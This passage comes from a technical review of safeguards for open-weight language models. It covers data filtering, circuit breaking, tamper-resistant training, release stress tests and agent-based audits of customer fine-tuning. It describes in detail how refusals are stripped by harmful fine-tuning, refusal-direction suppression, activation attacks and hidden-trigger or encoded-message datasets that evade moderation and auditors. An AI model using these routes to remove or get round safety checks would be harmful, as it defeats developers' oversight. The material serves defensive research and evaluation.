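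Timing also matters for suppressing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi compared starting DETER's suppression steps at the beginning of pretraining with starting them 60% of the way through. In a model with 521 million weights, recovering medical knowledge took 13.5 times as much fine-tuning with the early start as it did after filtering alone, and 16.0 times as much with the late start. But the late start also did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. In their smallest model, suppression worked without any filtering, but combining the two gave much more resistance for the same loss of general ability. They attribute this to ordinary pretraining, which without a filter keeps teaching the subject that the suppression steps are meant to remove.

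### Filtering plus circuit breaking

The best evidence that two layers can cover each other's gaps comes from *Deep Ignorance*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but advises against relying on it alone, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether circuit breaking could close that gap.

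The researchers used several kinds of attack on biology knowledge. In the few-shot attack, the prompt contained 16 other questions with their answers. In the activation attack, an algorithm spent 64 steps searching for a change to the activations that would make the model answer a set of 32 questions correctly. The researchers then applied that change while the model answered new questions. The fine-tuning attack was the full run of 305 million tokens.

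They also built a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions to see whether the models could use supplied text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. The models took the test once without the abstracts and once with them.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
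|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | Some resistance | More resistance | Best |
| Change to the activations | Better when rating each answer separately | Better on multiple choice, with latent adversarial training added | Best |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Resisted | Failed | Resisted, perhaps slightly better |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Resisted | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer supplied | Failed | Failed | Failed |

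The result in the last row probably comes from two separate failures in sequence. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the model can then use the supplied passage in place of the knowledge it lacks. If so, the combined attack requires little more than the fine-tuning needed to undo circuit breaking, and a stronger filter wouldn't help. The developer would need a version of circuit breaking that survives fine-tuning.

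On a hosted service, a model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could serve a filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. Circuit breaking would interfere with this, so a provider with such a plan should leave it out of the version for trusted users.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false knowledge on top of the filter, with the poor results already described. They had Claude rewrite the papers into two sets of false documents, one with changes that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with radical changes and many references to high-school cell biology. The failure was a surprise because Anthropic had earlier reported a successful small-scale demonstration of the idea. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that rewriting each document separately produced unrelated errors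 rather than a coherent false belief. Casper and colleagues still think false beliefs could complement refusal training and unlearning, but they list editing beliefs without side effects as an unsolved problem.

### Adding tamper resistance without breaking the rest

A tamper-resistant objective that doesn't change the model's outputs would be the easiest to add last. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, SpecDef. It greatly enlarges a few of the main components of some weight matrices, then inserts an extra layer after each of these matrices to cancel the change.

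Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies by 1. SpecDef might change these numbers to 2,000 and 0.001, so the output is still twice the input. But a small change to the second number now moves the output 1,000 times as far, which makes the error curve a million times as sharply. Training then has to take steps about a million times smaller to stay stable, and updates that small may have no effect.

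The change takes seconds to make, and took less than 15 for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. Because the outputs stay almost the same, refusal and unlearning should work as well at release as they did before the change. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama 3.1 whose biology knowledge ELM had already suppressed. On its own, that suppression was easy to undo, as 20 to 120 steps of fine-tuning raised the WMDP-Bio score from 20% to above 60%.

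SpecDef slows ordinary fine-tuning, but Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore normal training speed by making the model somewhat larger. They show that the same limit applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. SpecDef is therefore better suited to preventing accidental damage than to stopping a determined attacker.

TAR and SEAM leave a different gap. They prepare a model for fine-tuning, but someone can also suppress its refusal direction without training it. Kuo and colleagues designed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) to close this gap. At each step, ART simulates the suppression on a copy of the weights, θ̃, and minimises

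L = −a · log N(harmful; θ̃) + b · N(refusal; θ)

where N is the next-token loss, and a and b are weights. The first term makes harmful answers improbable after the suppression, and the second keeps the released model refusing. ART can be trained on top of TAR or SEAM.

The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama 3.1. The last column shows the higher figure in each row, since an attacker can choose which attack to use.

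| Training | Fine-tuning | Suppressed refusal direction | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| SEAM + ART | 73.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| TAR + ART | 43.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

Combining TAR with ART protects modestly better than either layer alone. The stronger attack succeeds on 67.0% of requests against the pair, compared with 76.8% against ART alone, which is the better of the two layers by this measure. Combining SEAM with ART is no better than using ART alone. An attacker who tried both attacks on every request would probably have higher success rates than the figures above.

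The side effects didn't simply add up either, so a developer can't predict the side effects of a combination from those of its parts. In a separate experiment with Gemma 3, a small 2025 model, ART alone raised needless refusals from 0% to 11%, but adding ART to a TAR model lowered them from 13.5% to 5%.

All of these combinations protect refusal but leave the knowledge in the model. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will probably require removing that knowledge too.

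### Compression and later edits

Compressing or editing a finished model can disturb its safeguards. Developers and users often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers may also edit individual facts that have gone out of date.

The broadest test is now history. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tried 417 combinations of editing, compression and unlearning, mainly on Llama 3. They applied each pair in both orders and computed two numbers from the scores, s₁₂ and s₂₁:

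order-free error = 1 − max(s₁₂, s₂₁)

order sensitivity = |s₁₂ − s₂₁|

Order-free error is low if at least one order works well, and order sensitivity is low if the order makes little difference. With gradient difference for unlearning and fine-tuning for editing, the order-free error for edits was 0.01 and the order sensitivity was 0.67, so 99% of the edits worked in the better order and only 32% in the worse one. With RMU for unlearning, at least 99% worked in either order.

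Compression generally made unlearning harder, so Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend unlearning before compressing. How much the order mattered depended on the compression method. When they combined RMU with one way of storing weights in four bits, the order changed the WMDP score by 18 points, compared with one point for another four-bit method.

The problem again did not show up in MMLU scores. For one pair of editing and pruning methods, changing the order in which they were applied changed the success of the edits by 24 points but had almost no effect on MMLU.

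It is better to unlearn before compressing a model than after, so a company that wants to unlearn something from a compressed model it has downloaded should start from the uncompressed version if there is one. A developer who releases open weights can't stop users from compressing them, but can test the most common compressed versions before release.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues didn't include refusal training or tamper resistance, and later work on order is narrower. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trains four copies of a model through the same four stages, with the safety stage in a different position for each copy, then applies the same unlearning to all four. This is a good design for studying order, but the unlearning targets the safety training itself. A developer would want the same experiment with dangerous knowledge as the target.

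### A layer that expects refusal to fail

Most layers are meant to stop an attack from succeeding. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich assumes that someone will remove the refusals from an open-weight model, and tries to control what the model produces afterwards. The model should refuse normally at release but give fluent, subtly wrong answers once its refusals are gone.

To build the training data, Russinovich collects dangerous answers from a copy of the model without refusals and has that copy rewrite each one so that a single critical element is wrong. Training then minimises

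L = −log p(d | x; refusal suppressed) − log p(r | x) + 2 · D

Here d is the falsified answer, r is the model's original refusal, and D measures how far the model's behaviour on harmless requests has drifted. The last two terms protect the earlier layers, which most tamper-resistant objectives don't explicitly do. Later rounds attack the current model, sample its answers, and use DPO to favour flawed answers over usable ones.

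A simpler experiment shows that training can tie behaviour to the removal of refusal. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase while its refusal was suppressed. The model then produced the phrase in 0.55% of answers normally and in 99.98% after an attack. With ordinary training, it produced the phrase in 78.31% of answers normally and in 0.14% after an attack.

The full method met its targets on seven of eight models. After an attack on those seven, 51% to 90% of answers to new dangerous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, according to a grader model. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. More than half of the answers were still falsified in this way after two attempts to remove refusals by reinforcement learning.

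This use of falsehood works better than the false documents in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because it trains a general habit of answering wrongly instead of trying to replace the model's beliefs one by one. But the correct knowledge is still in the weights, and sampling can recover it. When Russinovich combined 64 answers to each request, he got a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of requests with Qwen3-14B, 25% with Gemma 4, and 62.5% with Qwen3.5-27B. Each figure comes from only 24 requests.

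The method also does nothing against jailbreak prompts on the unmodified model, and it fails if the original model is already public, since an attacker can use that one instead. A wrong procedure may still be unsafe, so Russinovich says real use would need closer supervision of the false answers.

Russinovich chose not to unlearn the dangerous knowledge because unlearning is so easy to reverse, but says the approaches can be combined. Two difficulties are likely, though neither has been tested. First, the *Fool's Gold* recipe starts from the model's own competent answers, and a well-filtered model would produce few of them. Second, the recipe may conflict with ART. Under the same simulated attack, ART makes harmful-looking answers less probable, while *Fool's Gold* makes a flawed version of them more probable, so a developer should probably choose one or the other.

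### The missing test of all three layers

No published experiment appears to have combined knowledge removal, refusal training and a tamper-resistant objective in one model and measured all three. Tamirisa and colleagues came close when they trained the biology version of TAR from a model that already had refusal training. But they reported only the biology version's knowledge and general accuracy, and tested refusal on a separately trained version.

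O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was delicate, took a lot of compute, and in earlier tests had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model. They did add latent adversarial training, which they consider similar to TAR, to circuit breaking. The combination resisted some prompt-based attacks better than circuit breaking alone, but otherwise performed about the same. None of these models had refusal training.

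A developer can get a useful measure of what each of three layers adds by training four models instead of all eight possible combinations. One model has all three layers, and each of the others lacks a different one. If removing a layer changes none of the results, that layer adds no protection against the tested attacks and may only reduce the model's ability.

The developer should also save a copy of the model after each training stage and run the same tests on every copy. These should include a relearning test, because a later stage can make suppressed knowledge easier to recover without changing the WMDP score. They should also include harmful requests from many domains, harmless requests that resemble them, and questions about the sciences closest to the removed subject. Comparing the results shows which stage caused any damage. The developer can then go back to the copy saved before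 that stage and repeat the stage with examples from the damaged layer in the retain set. Because this repair involves more training, the developer should test every layer again afterwards.

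## Stress-testing the finished model before release

A developer who has combined several safeguards in one model needs to know how much work it takes to undo them and, if the weights will be open, needs to know this before release. To find out, testers attack the finished model as a hostile user would and measure what the resulting model can do.

A sound test has six steps:

1. Write down who the attacker is, what they can spend, and which result would stop the release.
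2. Prepare an undefended twin, a version of the model without the safeguard in question, and attack both in the same way.
3. Try many settings for each attack, and repeat the strongest attacks with different random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the data.
4. Measure general capability alongside harmfulness after every attack.
5. Keep training well past the budget that the safeguard rehearsed, and save copies of the model along the way.
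6. Report the worst result at each budget.

The number to report for a budget B is

H(B) = max h(a), over all attacks a that cost at most B and leave u(a) ≥ 0.9 · u₀

Here h(a) is the harmfulness score after attack a, u(a) is the model's capability after the attack, and u₀ is its capability before. The factor 0.9 is a convention that excludes attacks that make the model comply but ruin its capability. The safeguard's benefit is H for the twin minus H for the defended model. To test whether knowledge is gone, the tester can replace h with the WMDP-Bio score.

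### Naming the attacker

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that developers should make claims about their models as narrow as the ratings given to safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. If developers don't specify the attacker, readers are likely to take "tamper-resistant" to mean much more than anyone tested.

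The choice of attacker also determines what counts as success, since a safeguard that fails against deliberate tampering may still prevent accidental damage. It is just as important to decide before testing which result would stop the release, because a bad score is easy to excuse after seeing it.

### How two early defences failed their re-tests

In 2024, Qi and colleagues re-tested two defences, RepNoise on Llama 2 and TAR on Llama 3. They used the models that each defence's developers had released and attacked them only by fine-tuning, which both defences were meant to resist. The models are old, but the mistakes in the original tests are easy to repeat.

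In the original RepNoise tests, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But the code never shuffled those examples, so each attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (the size of each training step), the most harmful of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as undefended Llama 2 after the same attack. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, had already reported that the defence survived three passes over the data with one random seed but broke in a single pass with another at the same learning rate.

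TAR had the same weakness. Its developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had reported that two 1,000-step attacks failed completely and that a third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. Across five runs of each attack, the best run exceeded 60% for all three, not far below the original model's score. The developers confirmed that the results varied. They also found that their software had been replacing the seeds they chose with a default one, which was one cause of the discrepancy. Testers should therefore check that repeated runs differ.

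Repeating a training run helps an attacker in the same way as repeating a prompt. An attack that works in 30% of runs will probably fail for a tester who tries it once, but an attacker who tries it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Even five failures in a row are weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row in about 5% of cases.

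Other small changes had large effects. When Qi and colleagues switched from RepNoise's own training code to a widely used library, the defended model became consistently as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, one slightly different set of training settings restored most of the biology knowledge in every run. They had reason to try new settings because TAR's protection seemed to depend on harmful training going wrong in its first few steps. Security researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an adaptive attack. A test without one mostly measures how well the defence handles attackers who are unfamiliar with it.

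The format of the questions also affected the scores. The first released version of TAR scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions as chat messages and read the full written answers. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned their training data and released a second version without this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. After repairing a safeguard, developers need to rerun the whole set of tests, including those it passed before.

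Qi and colleagues also ran relearning tests on data that contained none of the restricted material, and found that neither TAR nor RepNoise had removed what it was supposed to remove. The TAR model largely regained its biology knowledge after training on TAR's own retain set, and 100 harmless examples brought back much of the RepNoise model's harmful behaviour.

Finally, averaging results across attacks made TAR look stronger than it was. In the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were the same fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only two attacks used low-rank adapters. Both got past the defence, but they counted for only 7% of the average.

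### TamperBench: many settings and a limit on damage

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test different models and defences against the same attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five hardened versions of Llama 3 that other teams had released. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model: two that fine-tune on harmless data, six that fine-tune on harmful data, and one that changes the activations but not the weights. For each pairing of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%.

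That makes 360 trials per model. Based on the cost of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, 360 runs of 500 steps on a model with about 7 billion weights would cost roughly $900 to $3,100, excluding grading of the answers. A small company and many attackers could afford this.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. The scores for the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights were between 0.86 and 0.90. One specialised attack was the most damaging on 14 of the models, with an average score of 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so attackers hardly need the specialised attack. Smaller searches on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave scores of 0.88 and 0.93.

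The limit on lost capability keeps the test from exaggerating the danger. Without it, the search lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged is probably of little use to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions as their only measure of capability in these experiments. They checked this measure against four other tests. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, the score on each of the other tests did too in 79% to 89% of cases.

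The 10% limit compares an attacked model with the same model before the attack, so it doesn't count capability lost when the defence was added. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but before any attack the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for ordinary Llama 3. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the score was still only 24% when a language model graded the answers regardless of format. Testers need to report the defended model's capability at release next to the twin's.

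The results also depended on the grader. Hossain and colleagues scored everything a second time with a small model trained to imitate the StrongREJECT grader. TAR then averaged 0.41 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for ordinary Llama 3, so its protection looked much stronger than in the first scoring. The TAR model is still hard to recommend because it lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score.

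Hossain and colleagues themselves also trained seven defences into three models. On both chat models, Booster, SDD and two others scored within 0.04 of the undefended model's average across malicious attacks. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9% and still left them harmful after an attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data mix did similar damage, so the data or the training settings probably caused CTRL's drop. Testers can check whether a defence's special method is responsible by training another copy of the model on the same data without that method.

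Some defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues first searched for the defence settings that worked best against this attack, then for the best attack on the tuned defences. Booster reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3. A version of TAR reduced the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama 3. Against the full-strength attack, none of these tuned defences kept the score below 0.82.

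The weaker attack resembles fine-tuning by a customer of a hosted service whose data contains a few bad examples, so the result is useful evidence for a provider who can limit the number of training steps. It provides almost no evidence about models with open weights.

### Continuing the attack

TamperBench searches for the most damaging attack settings. Zloczower and colleagues instead kept the attack the same and trained for longer. They applied each of six defences separately to four models: Llama 2 and Zephyr from 2023, Llama 3.1 from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025. They then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, at each of three learning rates. This gave 72 runs, plus 12 on the undefended versions of the models. In each run they saved 21 copies of the model and tested each copy on 1,000 new harmful requests and 600 questions about general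 knowledge and reasoning.

The harmfulness score rose in all 72 defended runs, by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences had almost no effect. Without the undefended model's score for comparison, a tester might think the defences had held harmfulness to a middling level.

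Here are the final results of four runs at the highest learning rate. VAA is a defence that trains the model to refuse even when its weights are changed, and emphasises the examples on which the model does worst.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
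| Qwen3 with VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine had the worst outcome for a defender, because the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell as the model broke down, so the attacker gained little by continuing the attack.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general failure. The defended model's harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But it was already much less capable than undefended Zephyr at release (0.425 compared with 0.664), which may partly explain why its answers were so little use. VAA also did worse on other models, and each run used only one seed. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the protection would survive a longer attack.

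### Reading a cost curve

Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness, with capability below it, against the amount of harmful text the attacker has trained on. They call these graphs cost curves. The Zephyr run with CTRAP is worth reading closely.

The left end is the released model, which has a harmfulness of 0.028 and a capability of 0.574. Undefended Zephyr has a capability of 0.664, so the defence lowers capability by 0.09 before any attack.

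The key feature of each curve, read from left to right, is the point where harmfulness starts to climb. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so steps 33 to 331 take up about as much space as steps 331 to 3,375, and a long flat stretch on the left may represent only a few minutes of training. The attack also used smaller updates at the start of every run, so even an undefended model's curve begins flat. Only a gap between the defended and undefended curves is evidence of resistance. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, within the same range of training as in the undefended run.

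At the right end, harmfulness has reached 0.521 and capability has fallen from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of about 13%. The final model therefore wouldn't count as a successful attack under TamperBench's 10% rule. But an attacker could use a copy saved earlier in the run, which might be more useful to them. The relevant result is the highest harmfulness among saved copies with a capability score of at least 0.517, which is 90% of the original.

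The curve also helps testers decide when to stop. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from earlier work on attacks against neural networks, which is to extend the attack until doubling the number of steps no longer makes it more successful. If a tester runs out of money before then, the result applies only to that budget.

### What prompt tests miss

Many developers test a model only by sending it prompts. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before their open release included no tampering. To see what prompt-only testing misses, the researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 and tested the resulting models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for some of the methods.

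| Method | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After circuit breaking, fine-tuning attacks revealed knowledge that prompt attacks had missed. The best of five prompt attacks raised the score by two points, so a tester using only prompts would conclude that nearly all of the knowledge was gone. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted these attacks much better, but the resulting model's conversation was rated 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

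Tampering tests are also useful for a hosted model whose weights will stay private. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so prompt tests give only a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. Che and colleagues compared attacks on 65 models, most of them saved at different stages of the eight unlearning methods. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack. This was still true of 60 models when the UK AI Security Institute contributed prompt attacks that the people building the defences hadn't seen. A fine-tuning attack therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what an unknown jailbreak might extract. The fine-tuning attacks also took less computation than the strongest prompt searches. But all 65 models came from Llama 3, so the pattern may be weaker in other models.

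Testing with fine-tuning attacks alone isn't enough either. In 2026, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reported that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning can fail under tampering that needs fewer resources and no training.

### gpt-oss: a test that supported release

The best-documented case of such a test informing a release is OpenAI's gpt-oss, published in August 2025. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Most academic tests assume a far weaker attacker.

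OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, by fine-tuning it as an attacker might. It first trained away the refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen kinds of answer. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. OpenAI next trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and the other in cybersecurity, on 264 practice hacking challenges.

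OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, its own hosted model, and of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which anyone could already download. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 through jailbreaks.

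In biology, the attacked gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The model still scored below o3, and without hints it completed none of the simulated network attacks. Most of its failures came from poor general skills such as managing time and using tools, which training on hacking challenges did little to improve.

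OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the attacked model did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The argument for release assumed that the safeguards would fail, and rested on how little an attacker would then gain. The first stage of the attack removed the refusals. The data filter, which had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets, also seems to have done little. OpenAI had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to compare with, so it used o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had seen the full amount. After refusals were trained away in both models, gpt-oss was about as good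 at biology as its general ability would predict.

That is a sound way to argue, and perhaps the only honest one for open weights at present, but an argument from low capability is only as good as the effort to raise that capability. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data was small, that its tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by continuing pretraining on the documents it had filtered out. Training methods and public data also keep improving after a release, so later fine-tuning could raise the capability of the same weights further than the original test did.

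OpenAI compared its maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that had not been fine-tuned this way. This was cautious in one respect, because it understates what the other models could do and makes gpt-oss look like a larger step than it was. But if developers justify each release by showing that the model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, successive releases can still reach a dangerous level. OpenAI acknowledges this and recommends judging a model's absolute risk as well.

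Few developers have published anything similar. In a survey first posted in 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. Newer open models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 have come out since, and a company that wants to build on one can check its technical report for such tests. Refusal rates for the unmodified model are not a substitute, because they don't show how the model behaves after an attacker fine-tunes it.

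### An acceptance checklist

A developer can use these questions before release, and a customer or regulator can ask the developer the same questions. If the answer to any of them is no, the test supports a narrower claim than "tamper-resistant".

- Did the testers fix the attacker, the budget and the failing score before they saw any results?
- Did an undefended twin get the same attacks, with the same number of trials?
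- Did the testers run the strongest attacks with at least five seeds, and report the worst run?
- Did they attack through prompts, activations and weights, including one attack designed for this safeguard and one that used only harmless data?
- Did they report capability before and after each attack, next to the twin's?
- Did they extend the attack until doubling it made no difference, or state the budget at which they stopped?
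- Did someone who hadn't built the safeguard run some of the attacks?
- If the safeguards failed within the budget, did the testers also try hard to make the attacked model dangerous, and does the case for release rest on that result?

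## Auditing models fine-tuned on the developer's own service

A stress test before release can't cover everything customers will later train a model to do. But on a hosted service, the developer can examine each fine-tuned version before the customer can use it. The developer also has the training data and both the original and fine-tuned models, which outside auditors rarely have together.

### The steps of an audit

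The best-documented audit of this kind comes from Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), who tested an AI auditing agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their agent could use its tools in any order, but a provider could sensibly arrange the work like this:

1. Inspect the training data. The auditor reads some examples closely and has another model summarise the whole set in chunks, so that a few odd examples in a large file don't go unseen.
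2. Question both models. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original and the fine-tuned model. A harmful answer counts against the job mainly if the original would have refused.
3. Run a harmfulness test suited to the data. The auditor takes a fixed set of harmful requests and adapts them to the instructions, format or language that the customer trained on.
4. Assign a risk score and write down the evidence for it.
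5. Release, hold or escalate. A low score releases the model. A middling one holds it while somebody repairs it, and a high one sends it to a second reviewer, who can block it and look into the account.

Egler and colleagues used a single cut-off between harmful and harmless, so the three outcomes suggested in the last step go beyond their study.

The audit has to cover every version of the model that the customer can use. OpenAI keeps usable copies from each of the last three passes through the data, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and deploy the partly trained model after a safety evaluation (Muralidharan, 2025, *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning*).

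### Why simple checks miss harmful jobs

Early attacks on hosted services were crude. In 2023, Qi and colleagues overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 10 openly harmful examples for $0.20, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. A filter that reads examples one at a time can catch such data, but not a job in which each example is harmless and only the whole set teaches something harmful.

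Egler and colleagues ran their attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text. It flagged nothing in most of the datasets. In one, it flagged some examples, but these all came from an ordinary public dataset, and it missed every adversarial example.

A standard harmfulness test can fail because a model may misbehave only when prompts resemble its training data. One of the attacked models gave harmful answers to 31% of requests when the prompts followed a pattern from the training data, but to only 0.7% with ordinary instructions. With ordinary instructions, a harmless model fine-tuned on Alpaca, the public set of everyday instructions, gave harmful answers to 7.3%. A provider who tested only with ordinary instructions would have considered the attacked model safer.

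### Testing an auditing agent

Egler and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, all from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Eight were adversarial, and the team confirmed that each attack worked before including it. Some dropped their refusals when given a certain instruction or trigger, and others exchanged encoded harmful messages. All eight had got past OpenAI's existing defences.

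The five benign jobs were difficult cases too. Two used general instruction data. The other three trained models to link proteins to diseases, write in Kashmiri, or write insecure code for teaching purposes.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, with instructions but no special training. It could use six tools:

- view individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole dataset
- send the same prompt to both models
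- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests
- run that test in a form tailored to the training data
- write and run Python code, for example to decode messages

The agent ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10, where 9 or 10 meant severe and systematic safety failures. With each set of tools, the team audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the share of adversarial audits that the agent flagged at three false positive rates.

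| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questioning both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questioning, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questioning, tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questioning, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
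| Data, questioning, tailored test, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same four, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result is the 56.2% in the last row. Reading the training data was the most useful single step, because the agent learned from it what to look for. Tailoring the test to the data raised detection from 1.9% to 45.3% with no false positives allowed.

With the full set of tools and a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once. It did worst on an attack whose data contained no visible sign of harm. In one audit, the model trained on that data gave harmful answers to 4.3% of requests in the standard test, compared with 5.3% for the original model.

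The choice of auditing model also mattered. With only the data and questioning tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. The team couldn't use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. A provider therefore needs an auditing model that is allowed to do this work. Newer models would probably catch more, though attackers can use newer models too. A customer might also plant text in the dataset to mislead the auditor. The team's attempts to distract it failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

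### One benign audit in a hundred

The 1% false positive rate is one benign audit out of 100. With the full set of tools, the cut-off was a score of 9, and one benign audit reached it. Raising the cut-off to 10 would clear that model, but detection would fall from 56.2% to 6.2%, because most of the attacks the agent caught scored exactly 9. If that benign audit had scored one point lower, the agent would have caught 56.2% of attacks with no false positives, and the full set of tools would have looked clearly the best.

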